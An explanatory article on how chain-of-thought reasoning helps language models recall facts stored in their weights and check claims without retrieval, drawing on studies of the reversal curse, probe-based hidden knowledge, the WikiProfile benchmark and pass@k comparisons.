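# Chain-of-thought prompting for recalling stored facts and checking claims

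## What it means for a model to hold a fact it does not state

A large language model learns to continue text, and in doing so it stores many facts about the world in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge ("parameter" is another word for weight) to distinguish them from facts that a user or a search engine supplies in the model's input. A model does not state all of its parametric knowledge on request. It may complete a sentence correctly and then answer a plain question about the same fact incorrectly. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out reasoning before its answer, began as a technique for arithmetic and logic problems. It also helps the model recall some facts that it fails to give when asked directly, which matters when a model has to check a claim, or its own draft, from memory alone.

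Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, illustrate the gap with the rock band Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model may fill in the club's name when given the opening of the relevant Wikipedia passage, yet fail when asked only where Oasis played their first gig. Or it may answer that question but fail when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The example is hypothetical, but the researchers found many failures of both kinds when they questioned 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

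### How a model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one run through its layers, called a forward pass, the network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again, so a ten-token answer takes ten forward passes. In training, the network predicts the next token in existing documents, and its weights are repeatedly adjusted to make the actual next token more probable.

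If the training text often said that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, the model's weights come to favor "Boardwalk" after similar words. The model has learned a tendency to continue certain contexts in certain ways, and it does not look up a record labelled "Oasis". A question is a different context from the sentence that taught the fact, so the tendency may or may not carry over.

The best-known case of a model failing to state a fact it was trained on comes from *The Reversal Curse*, in which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They used invented celebrities so that nothing in the model's earlier training could help or interfere, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes. GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random. They then trained a model further on sentences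 such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they prompted it with the description, it was no more likely to produce the correct name than a random word. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, by which a few items occur very often and most occur rarely, so a rare fact may never appear in both orders.

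Researchers dispute whether the reversed fact is absent in such cases or present but inaccessible. Calderon and colleagues find that models pick the right answer to a reversed question from four options about as well as they do for a forward question, and sometimes better. They conclude that the association exists but that models have trouble producing the answer unaided. This need not conflict with the result of Berglund and colleagues, who controlled the direction in which each invented fact appeared in training, whereas a real fact from Wikipedia has probably also appeared elsewhere, in different wording and perhaps in the reverse direction.

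### Closed-book answering and closed-book checking

The term "closed-book question answering" comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), whose experiments gave models only a question, to measure how much they had stored. In *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021), experiments with a model called BART pointed to two separate difficulties, remembering the details and answering questions after having remembered them. The paper suggests asking models to recall relevant knowledge explicitly as they answer, which is close to what chain-of-thought prompting turned out to do.

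A related task is checking a claim closed-book. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) defines it for atomic claims, which each contain a single fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris". The checker receives only the claim, without search results, documents or the conversation in which the claim arose, and returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the claim is true. The score may come from the model's written verdict or from its internal activity while it processes the claim. In a simpler version, the model gives its verdict in words. In one experiment in *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B had to use only its stored knowledge to label claims as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or subject to conflicting evidence. It also had to write three questions and answers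 about the claim, which took the place of evidence from a search.

Most fact-checking systems split a text into atomic claims, retrieve passages for each, and have a model judge whether the passages support the claim. Vazhentsev and colleagues point out that this is different from judging whether the claim is true, since a claim can agree with a retrieved passage and still be false. Retrieval can also add from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds per claim, and it fails when the search returns the wrong pages. A closed-book checker avoids these problems but depends entirely on what the model has stored and can recall.

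A model can still answer from memory when it is given documents. *Cited but Unused* (2026) altered the documents so that none contained the value the model remembered. Some answers gave the remembered value anyway, with a citation. In one set of 35 such claims, none of the cited passages contained the value. An automatic checker that compared each claim with its cited passage did no better than chance at identifying these claims. So how well a model uses its memory still matters in systems that look things up.

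### Chain of thought, from a prompt to a habit

Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). It was already common to put a few solved examples in the prompt before the question, and they added the working to those examples. In the best-known one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary example would give only the answer, 11, but this one also shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model is then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answers 27 after ordinary examples, but after worked ones it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9.

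Eight worked examples of this kind more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The gain appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters, because smaller ones wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense. The gain was larger on harder problems, and on single-step problems the examples helped very little or lowered scores.

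The examples also covered tasks other than arithmetic, including a test of whether statements about sport are plausible. One example gives the sentence "Joao Moutinho caught the screen pass in the NFC championship", states that Moutinho is a soccer player and that the NFC championship is part of American football, and then answers no. Wei and colleagues presented this as commonsense reasoning, but it is also a way to check a claim without consulting a source, by writing out the relevant facts before the verdict.

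A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that chain-of-thought prompting could work without worked examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then fed everything back with a second prompt that asked for the final answer. With a model of the GPT-3 family, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on the arithmetic set MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA, where the answers depend more on background knowledge than on working, it fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that call for several unstated facts, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but most of that gain had to do with the format of the answer, since a different wording of the request for the final answer raised the score without reasoning to 54.3%. These results gave readers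 in 2022 good reason to think that chain of thought helped with calculation but was of little use for memory.

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. The model makes several attempts at a problem, each consisting of some reasoning and an answer, and training makes the attempts that end correctly more probable. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, observe that such models then reason step by step in other fields as well, without a prompt telling them to. But the training rewards reasoning that solves problems, and this kind of reasoning may not help a model recall stored facts. Ma and Hewitt find that the way these models reason when recalling facts can be improved.

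Many recent models are useful for research on recall because they can answer with reasoning on, writing a chain of thought first, or with reasoning off. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) uses such "hybrid" models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B). Because the weights, and therefore the stored knowledge, are the same in both modes, any difference between the answers must come from how the model uses that knowledge.

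### The puzzle of the one-step fact

In the cafeteria problem, the model writes down an intermediate result, the number 3, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, and later tokens can build on it. A question about a single fact has no such intermediate step. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) gives the example "What year was Mary Engle Pennington inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame?" Gemini 2.5 Flash answers 2019 with reasoning off, which is wrong, and 2018 with reasoning on, which is right. This suggests that a model can have the year in its weights and still fail to state it.

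Let *x* be the question, *y* the answer and *c* the chain of thought. With reasoning off, the model samples its answer from p(*y* | *x*). With reasoning on, it first samples *c* from p(*c* | *x*) and then samples the answer from p(*y* | *x*, *c*). In closed-book use, the model generates *c* from the same weights as the answer, so *c* adds no outside information. Why, then, would conditioning on *c* make the right answer more probable?

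Wei and colleagues considered, and largely set aside, the idea that chain of thought works by giving a model better access to what it learned in training. To test it, they moved the reasoning in their examples after the answer. Scores dropped to about the level of ordinary prompting, and they concluded that the reasoning does more than activate knowledge. That seems right for mathematics, but the test has little bearing on the recall of facts. A mathematics problem supplies most of the facts needed to solve it. Also, a model writes its tokens in order, so reasoning that follows the answer comes too late to help the model recall facts for it. The experiment showed that merely including worked examples in the prompt doesn't activate much knowledge, but it left open whether text the model writes before its answer can help it recall facts.

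The Oasis example suggests that a model can store a fact but produce it only in some contexts. The puzzle assumes instead that a fact is either in the weights or not, and that any question will retrieve it if it is. If retrieval depends on context, text that changes the context can change the answer, even when it contains nothing new. In Ma and Hewitt's example, a model may name Canberra as Australia's capital more easily after going through the country's major cities and the idea of a purpose-built capital.

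A model might also work out a fact it never stored. It could reason that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, and so name the right club without having learned that the band played its first gig there. A correct answer after reasoning is therefore not always recalled, and an inference of this kind is a less reliable basis for checking a claim than recall.

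### Three reasons for silence

When a model fails to state a fact, there are three possible explanations, and an ordinary accuracy score counts them all alike.

The model may never have stored the fact, in which case no prompt can make the model recall it. Its training text may not have contained the fact, or the model may have been too small to retain it. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case, a family of models trained on anonymized text so that they would not learn facts. In a closed-book test on LAMA, a standard set of simple factual queries, these models scored between 0.7% and 3.9%, while counterparts trained on ordinary text scored between 12.5% and 40.3%.

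A model may also have stored a fact but fail to recall it when given a particular question, as with Oasis. Calderon and colleagues call this a lost key, and they call a fact that was not stored an empty shelf. The remedy for an empty shelf is a larger model or broader training data. For a lost key, they look to the later stages of training, which affect how a model uses what it has stored, and to reasoning at the time of answering.

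The remaining possibility is that the model reaches the fact and withholds it, for instance because its training discourages the answer.

What someone using a model as a checker should do next depends on these differences. Suppose a draft says that Oasis played their first gig at the Haçienda, another Manchester club, and the model doesn't object. If the model never stored the correct venue, its failure to object is no evidence for the claim, and further questioning may only produce confident fabrications, so the person needs a document. If it stored the venue but couldn't recall it, it might catch the error with reasoning on, or if someone asks it separately where the band first played. If it is withholding the venue, a longer chain of thought won't necessarily reveal it.

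False claims are probably harder to check for a model that has stored a fact but has trouble recalling it. A true claim contains the right answer, so the model only has to recognize it. The false claim about the Haçienda does not mention the Boardwalk, so the model has to recall that name itself to refute the claim properly.

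## How stored facts are told apart from missing ones

To tell whether a model stored a fact but failed to recall it or never stored it, researchers need evidence of storage that does not depend on the model's answer to the plain question. They have looked for it in the network's internal activity, in answers the model rated almost as likely as the one it gave, and in what the model writes when a prompt resembles its training text.

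### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, an earlier study by part of the team behind *Thinking to Recall*, argue that a single answer is a poor guide to what a model has stored. The answer may change with the wording of the question or the method for picking tokens, and a model that accepts "NYC" may still reject "New York City". So they look at how a model scores many candidate answers to one question. They define its knowledge of the question, K, as the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score:

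K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

A K of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. A tie counts as a failure.

K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to its output. The simplest is the probability of generating the answer, the product of its token probabilities. A second corrects this probability for the answer's length. The third is the probability that the model, given the question and a candidate answer, labels the candidate correct. The third score was the best of the three in every comparison.

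Internal scores can use anything the network computes while producing its output. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations in one layer as the model processes a question and an answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. If the probe's scores give a statistically significantly higher average K than the best external score, the difference is hidden knowledge.

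Suppose that a model has seven candidate answers to the question about Oasis, two of them correct, with these invented scores:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Haçienda | no | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| King Tut's | no | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| The Boardwalk | yes | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| The Roadhouse | no | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| The Boardwalk club | yes | 0.03 | 0.50 |
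| Band on the Wall | no | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| The Apollo | no | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the five incorrect ones gives ten pairs. "The Boardwalk" has a higher output probability than three of the wrong answers, and "The Boardwalk club" has a higher one than two, so the external K is 5/10, or 0.5. "The Boardwalk" has a higher probe score than all five wrong answers, and "The Boardwalk club" has a higher one than all but "The Haçienda", so the internal K is 9/10, or 0.9. The gap is 0.4, or 80% of the external score. The model would still usually answer "The Haçienda", although the probe of its activations mostly ranks the right club higher.

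The experiment used about 1,700 questions and three open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because such facts have one right answer and are hard to guess. Each model produced 1,000 randomly sampled answers to each question, plus one made by always taking the most probable token. Another language model compared every answer with the reference answer. For 64% of questions, the reference answer was missing from the samples, so the researchers added it.

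The probe gave a higher K than any external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average K was 40% higher, but the gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and only 14% for Llama. In a smaller run with Qwen3-32B, a model about four times as large, the gap was 12.5%. The amount of hidden knowledge therefore varies between models. Gekhman and colleagues do not establish why, but they suspect the later stages of training, which may concentrate probability on one answer or favor fluent answers over accurate ones.

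One real case concerns the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 as the bus's manufacturer, against 0.012 for "Volvo". Of the eight pairs of candidate answers, output probability ranked three correctly, the model's own judgment of each candidate ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples.

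All 1,000 sampled answers were wrong for 56% of the questions. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the reference answer, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. Drawing more samples does little to recover such facts. When the researchers used the probe to pick the best sampled answer, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates.

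### Answers that narrowly lost

In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024), Tao, Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure that needs no probe. A model that answers "Seattle" when asked for the capital of Washington State may have given "Olympia" a high probability too. Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the right answer is among the *k* most probable tokens. On questions drawn from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, LLaMA3-8B scored 17.2% with *k* = 1 and 57.9% with *k* = 5. It scored above 80% with *k* = 50, a small fraction of its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

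These figures probably overstate what the model has stored. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "Port" would count for both Portland and Portsmouth. Raising *k* also gives the model more chances to be right by luck. Hits@k ranks models differently from ordinary accuracy, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign that it measures something deeper. But on questions about books, with *k* = 100, LLaMA3-8B scored 67.8% and the much larger LLaMA3-70B only 44.2%. A noisy measure seems a likelier explanation than the smaller model having stored that much more about books.

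Their other experiment is more persuasive. Prompts often allow a model to answer "unsure", so the researchers blocked the tokens for that reply, which forced the model to give its next choice. On questions about the most frequently mentioned DBpedia entries, accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0% for LLaMA3-70B and from 9.8% to 13.6% for LLaMA3-8B, though neither model was given new information. Some of the extra right answers may be lucky guesses, and blocking "unsure" also leads to wrong answers where the model would otherwise have declined to answer.

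### Asking about one fact in ten ways

The companies behind the strongest models mostly do not give the access that probes and token probabilities require. Calderon and colleagues therefore use a model's behavior to define whether it has stored a fact. Their test set, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two things named in the same passage. For example, the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

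Each fact comes with ten questions. Two test whether the model has encoded the fact, and both supply the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer would come. In one, the model continues the text, which stops after the words "along with bassist". In the other, a question after the text asks who the bassist was. Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two are direct questions, which follow the order of the source and ask for the bassist, and two are reverse questions, which give the bassist's name, Paterson, and ask for the band. Each pair has one question worded close to Wikipedia and one worded as a person might ask it. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions.

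The researchers put every question to 13 models, eight times each, with reasoning on and with reasoning off. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the answers as correct, incorrect, partially correct (right but at a different level of detail) or other, which includes refusals. The grade of a question *q* leaves out the last two groups:

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

Suppose a model continues the passage about Love and Money eight times, giving five correct names, two incorrect ones and one partially correct one. The grade is 5 / (5 + 2), or 0.71. A fact counts as encoded if at least one of the two passage tasks has a grade above 0.5, so this one counts even if the model does badly on the other task. A fact counts as known only if all four recall questions have grades above 0.5. If the model scores 1.0 and 0.75 on the direct questions but 0.63 and 0.50 on the reverse ones, the fact is encoded but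 not known, because 0.50 is not above the threshold.

The reason for the lopsided rules is that one successful completion is enough to show that a fact is stored, while reliable recall should not depend on how someone asks. The researchers always test encoding with reasoning off, since a chain of thought might work the answer out from other facts. They test recall in both modes, which yields five profiles:

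| Profile | Encoded? | Known with reasoning off? | Known with reasoning on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not required |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

No profile covers facts that a model knows with reasoning off but has not encoded. These made up less than 0.5% of facts for every model, which suggests that the passage tasks rarely miss a fact the model can readily state.

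### How much the models store and how much they recall

With reasoning off, the strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. The table gives results for seven of the 13 models, as rounded percentages of all facts.

| Model, reasoning off | Encoded | Encoded and recalled | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98 | 72 | 26 |
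| GPT-5 | 95 | 62 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96 | 66 | 30 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 91 | 45 | 46 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76 | 36 | 40 |
| Gemma3-4B | 43 | 10 | 33 |
| Gemma3-1B | 14 | 1 | 13 |

For the smallest model, nearly all failures involve facts it has not encoded, while for the top three, most involve facts they have encoded but fail to recall. The pattern does not depend on the threshold of 0.5. When the researchers raised it to 0.99, which allows almost no mistakes, the strongest models still had nearly all the facts encoded. A second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the first on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 answers.

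Calderon and colleagues' figures for the Gemma models suggest that larger models store more facts and are also better at recalling them. Recall rises from about 6% of encoded facts in the 1B model to 24% in the 4B model and 47% in the 27B model. The researchers draw a less favorable conclusion, that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve its access to what it has stored. Facts that are encoded but not recalled do make up more of the total as the models grow, but the larger models also have far more encoded facts to recall, so recall improves while still lagging behind storage.

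The rule for "known" also affects the main result. GPT-5 recalled about 65% of its encoded facts when it had to pass all four questions, but 82.9% when only the direct questions counted. Someone who always asks in the order of the source would therefore find about one encoded fact in six out of reach, rather than one in three. The stricter figure is more relevant to checking claims, because a claim may not state a fact in the order the model learned it.

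Wording mattered much less than order. The researchers ran 104 statistical comparisons between questions close to Wikipedia's phrasing and questions in everyday language, and found no significant difference. This is surprising because many earlier studies found language models sensitive to small changes in a prompt. The reason may be that a rephrased question still names the same people and things, and that models rely mainly on these names to recall a fact.

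### Rare facts

Language models do worse on rare facts than on popular ones, and researchers have usually attributed this to limited storage. Calderon and colleagues used WikiProfile to test that explanation, comparing facts from the least-visited fifth of its Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a difference of 5 points. But of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a difference of 21.3 points.

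Multiplying these rates shows that Gemini-3-Pro both stored and recalled about 60% of the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones. If it had recalled rare facts at the same rate as popular ones, the figure for rare facts would have been about 80%. So recall accounts for roughly 20 of the 24 percentage points between the groups, and storage for only about 4.

The recall gap was larger than the encoding gap in 10 of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, for which storage remains a limit. Page views are only a rough measure of how often a fact occurs in training text, since many other documents may mention the subject of a page that few people read. The researchers expect a more direct measure would show the same trends more strongly.

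Help with checking claims is more useful for an obscure band than a famous one, because errors about the famous band are easier to notice. A strong model may well have stored the obscure fact, so failing to produce it when asked is only weak evidence that the fact is missing.

### The reversal curse

An experiment by Berglund and colleagues with invented celebrities shows how much the order in which a fact is stated can matter. After training on sentences that put the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne", GPT-3 gave the right name in 96.7% of tests that supplied the description, but the right description in 0.1% of tests that supplied the name. Using larger models, 30 paraphrases of each fact, and extra training on other facts shown in both orders did not help.

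The model can reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so it does not lack the logic. It has trouble only when it has to recall the fact from its weights.

A second test used real people. GPT-4 named a parent of 1,000 popular celebrities 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given a parent from these pairs, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. It identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Cruise as her son. Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative because they did not know what GPT-4's training text contained. GPT-4 might also have learned to avoid questions about private individuals, so they repeated the test on Llama-1 models without such training. Those models were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

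Part of the cause seems to be the way models learn. Next-token prediction trains a model to produce the second half of a sentence from the first, but not the first from the second. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in text, reached about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. Golovneva and colleagues instead changed the training text, giving models each passage both forwards and backwards with names kept intact. These models did far better on reversed questions. If models need such changes in training to recall a fact in reverse, then ordinary training on a single order probably never stored the reversed fact in a usable form.

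The reversal curse is milder on WikiProfile. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones, and 11 of the other 12 models also recalled less in reverse. This gap of about nine points is much smaller than the drop from 96.7% to 0.1%. Calderon and colleagues treat the reversal curse as a problem of recall, because reverse questions are harder only when the model has to produce the answer, not when it can choose from several options. That interpretation fits real facts better than invented ones, because many real facts appear in both orders in training text, while the model has seen the invented ones in only one order.

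Reverse questions remained harder than direct questions in two checks of whether the comparison was unfair to them. It could be unfair because the passage tasks that establish encoding have the same answers as the direct questions, so the model can already produce the direct answer to any fact that passes them. The researchers repeated the analysis on all facts, encoded or not, and also compared questions with the same type of answer, such as a person or a place.

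### Did the passage give the answer away?

WikiProfile's passages have a median length of about 100 words, and a well-informed reader could sometimes guess the missing name without having met the fact. Each such guess would make a missing fact look like one that is stored but can't be recalled, which would inflate the main result. It could also hide a real storage gap between rare and popular facts.

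Calderon and colleagues guarded against this when they chose the facts. The answer never appears in the passage before the gap, and the selection rules exclude answers that the passage makes obvious. For example, the rules would exclude "South Africa" as the missing words after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg", because anyone who knows the city can supply the country. Of 33,709 candidate answers, 12,031 passed the suitability checks, and later filters removed many of those. The researchers also tested encoding with reasoning off, so the model couldn't work out an answer in writing, and a lucky guess would have to recur in most of the eight samples to count.

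These precautions make easy guesses unlikely. The smallest Gemma model passed the encoding test for only 14% of the facts, which also suggests that the answers are hard to guess. But a strong model is trained on far more text than a small one and is better at guessing, so the small model's failures don't rule out guessing by the strong one. A better test would use passages about events after a model's training ended. The share of answers the model filled in correctly would estimate how much of the 95–98% is guesswork.

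### Does a probe show what the model knows?

The probe in *Inside-Out* is itself trained, so its success might reflect facts it learned during that training. Gekhman and colleagues kept the people and things in the probe's 2,000 training questions out of the test questions. They also trained other classifiers on the text of the questions and answers, without the model's internal activations. In a test where guessing would give 50%, these classifiers scored between 49% and 51%, while the probe scored 64%. Since the text alone gave results no better than guessing, the probe's signal must come from what the model computes when it processes the text.

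The probe also seems to use more than the model's output probabilities. In 9% of questions, its top-ranked answer was one that never came up in 1,000 samples. A probe that relied only on output probabilities would have ranked that answer near the bottom.

Activations could reflect doubt about a wrong answer without containing the right one. Many earlier studies used probes to label single statements true or false, and a general signal of uncertainty could be enough for that. Ranking all the candidates for one question is harder, because the probe has to place the correct answers above every plausible wrong answer.

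Even so, the probe receives the candidate answer as part of its input, so it detects something closer to recognition than to recall. The model's activations distinguish "Volvo Buses" from "BMW" once both names are supplied. That may be useful to a checker, who already has a claim to test, but it does not show that the model could have produced the name. Calderon and colleagues say that researchers still disagree about how reliably internal signals reveal stored facts. They suggest that much hidden knowledge consists of facts the model could state in the right context, which would explain why 1,000 attempts with the same prompt can fail where a different prompt might succeed.

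### Beyond Wikipedia

Developers tend to feature Wikipedia prominently in training text, and its facts often recur on other websites. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for other sources. Real claims are also rarely as clear-cut as the facts in WikiProfile, which leaves out any fact if one of the questions about it was ambiguous or had several right answers.

The results of Tao and colleagues suggest that storage is weaker elsewhere. With *k* = 100, LLaMA3-8B reached 90.5% on popular DBpedia entries, but 69.7% on popular films and 67.8% on popular books. The measure is equally loose for all three. A figure of 95–98% therefore does not justify assuming that a model has stored the minutes of a town council or the accounts of a small company. When a model can recall nothing about a claim of that kind, the more likely explanation is still that it has not stored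 the relevant facts.

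## How much reasoning recovers

With reasoning off, GPT-5 could not recall about a third of the facts in WikiProfile even though it had encoded them. When Calderon and colleagues asked the same questions with reasoning on, it recalled nearly two-thirds of these facts.

The researchers made this comparison for all 13 models. They prompted GPT-4.1 and Gemma3 to write a chain of thought because, unlike the Gemini-2.5, Gemini-3 and GPT-5 families, these are not reasoning models. In the reasoning models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not know with reasoning off. It produced only about 5–20% of the facts that a model had not encoded (5–15% according to a figure caption). The rates below are calculated from the share of facts in each of the five profiles.

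| Model | Chain of thought | Encoded but not known, reasoning off (% of all facts) | Share of these known with reasoning on | Share of non-encoded facts known with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | trained | 33.7 | 64% | 17% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | trained | 25.8 | 58% | 16% |
| GPT-5-mini | trained | 39.3 | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | trained | 31.1 | 42% | 4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | trained | 46.1 | 42% | 6% |
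| GPT-4.1 | prompted | 29.9 | 34% | 7% |
| Gemma3-27B | prompted | 40.2 | 21% | 2% |
| Gemma3-4B | prompted | 32.5 | 11% | 1% |

GPT-5-mini's result suggests that the wider range, 5–20%, is the right one. For the strongest models, the last column is based on very few facts. Gemini-3-Pro had failed to encode only about 40 facts, and reasoning recovered about six of them. GPT-5-mini had failed to encode about 360, so its 19% is a more reliable estimate.

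The difference between the last two columns is the main evidence that reasoning mostly helps a model recall stored facts and seldom helps it work out missing ones, but it probably exaggerates the contrast. A model may have narrowly failed just one of the four recall questions for an encoded fact, so a small improvement is enough to recover it, while it is likely to fail all four for a fact it never stored. The recovery rates also slightly overstate the benefit of reasoning, because they don't subtract the facts a model can recall without reasoning but loses with it.

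### Rare facts and reverse questions

Reasoning added the most percentage points where recall had been weakest. With reasoning, Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts rose by 20.1 points for rare facts, to 83.4%, and by 11.3 points for popular ones, to 95.9%. This narrowed the gap between rare and popular facts from about 21 points to 12.5. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap between the two question types from nine points to two.

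These gains are larger partly because there was more to recover. Reasoning recovered about 55% of the rare encoded facts that Gemini-3-Pro had missed and 73% of the popular ones, so rare facts remained harder to recall. GPT-5 recovered a little over 70% of what it had missed on both direct and reverse questions, so reasoning removed most of its added difficulty with reverse questions.

The popularity gap shrank in 8 of the 13 models, and the gap between direct and reverse questions shrank in 9. Most of the exceptions were Gemma3 models.

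### Answers that come within reach

WikiProfile requires a model to answer correctly more often than not. *Thinking to Recall* uses a more lenient standard, testing whether a model can produce the right answer even once in many attempts. Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of a difficult factual knowledge test, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills in templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" Each model answered every question 100 times in each mode.

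The researchers scored the answers with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If *c* of *n* answers to a question are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* answers that contain no correct one. Averaging pass@k over the questions gives the model's score.

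Suppose that 2 of 100 answers are correct. A single answer drawn from the 100 then has a 0.02 chance of being correct. If ten are drawn, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (90 × 89) / (100 × 99), or 0.19. If 50 are drawn, it is 1 − (50 × 49) / (100 × 99), or 0.75.

Comparing pass@*k* at large *k* can show whether reasoning brings up answers that the model almost never gives without it. Suppose the number of correct answers rises from 20 in 100 with reasoning off to 60 with reasoning on. Pass@1, the chance that a single answer is right, triples, but pass@50 is practically 1 in both modes because 50 attempts would almost always include a correct answer. If the number instead rises from 0 to 2, pass@1 improves by only 0.02, but pass@50 goes from 0 to 0.75. So if reasoning only makes fairly likely answers more likely, the curves for the two modes should meet as *k* grows. If they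 stay apart, reasoning has probably brought up some of the rare answers.

Gekhman and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning itself and found that it raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, often with a wider gap at large *k*. Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA-Verified nearly doubled at some values of *k*. Studies of mathematics and code have usually found gains only at small *k*, but they compare a model prompted to reason with a version of it trained to reason by reinforcement learning. Both versions write a chain of thought, so those studies measure the effect of the training.

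Here, "out of reach" means only that an answer did not appear in 100 samples. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 attempts. The sampling settings may also have widened the gap between reasoning on and off for Qwen3-32B. The researchers used its developers' recommended settings, which restrict each choice of token to the most probable ones. These tokens had to cover 95% of the probability with reasoning on, but only 80% with reasoning off. The stricter cut-off makes unlikely answers harder to produce, whether or not the model has stored them. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the same settings in both modes and still gained from reasoning.

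### What happens to a single answer

Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of *k* answers is right, but it doesn't show how to identify the right one. Someone who asks once gets the accuracy at *k* = 1. Turning reasoning on raised this accuracy for Gemini-2.5-Flash from 20.6% to about 28% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to about 57% on EntityQuestions. The figures with reasoning on leave out a few dozen questions. These gains are useful, but even with reasoning the model answered most of the SimpleQA-Verified questions incorrectly.

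A model could also raise its pass@50 by guessing more widely, for example by naming a different year each time. This can be checked on WikiProfile, where Calderon and colleagues used the eight answers to each question to estimate how many correct answers a new set of eight would contain. If reasoning only made the answers more varied, more questions would get at least one correct answer in eight, but fewer would get seven or eight.

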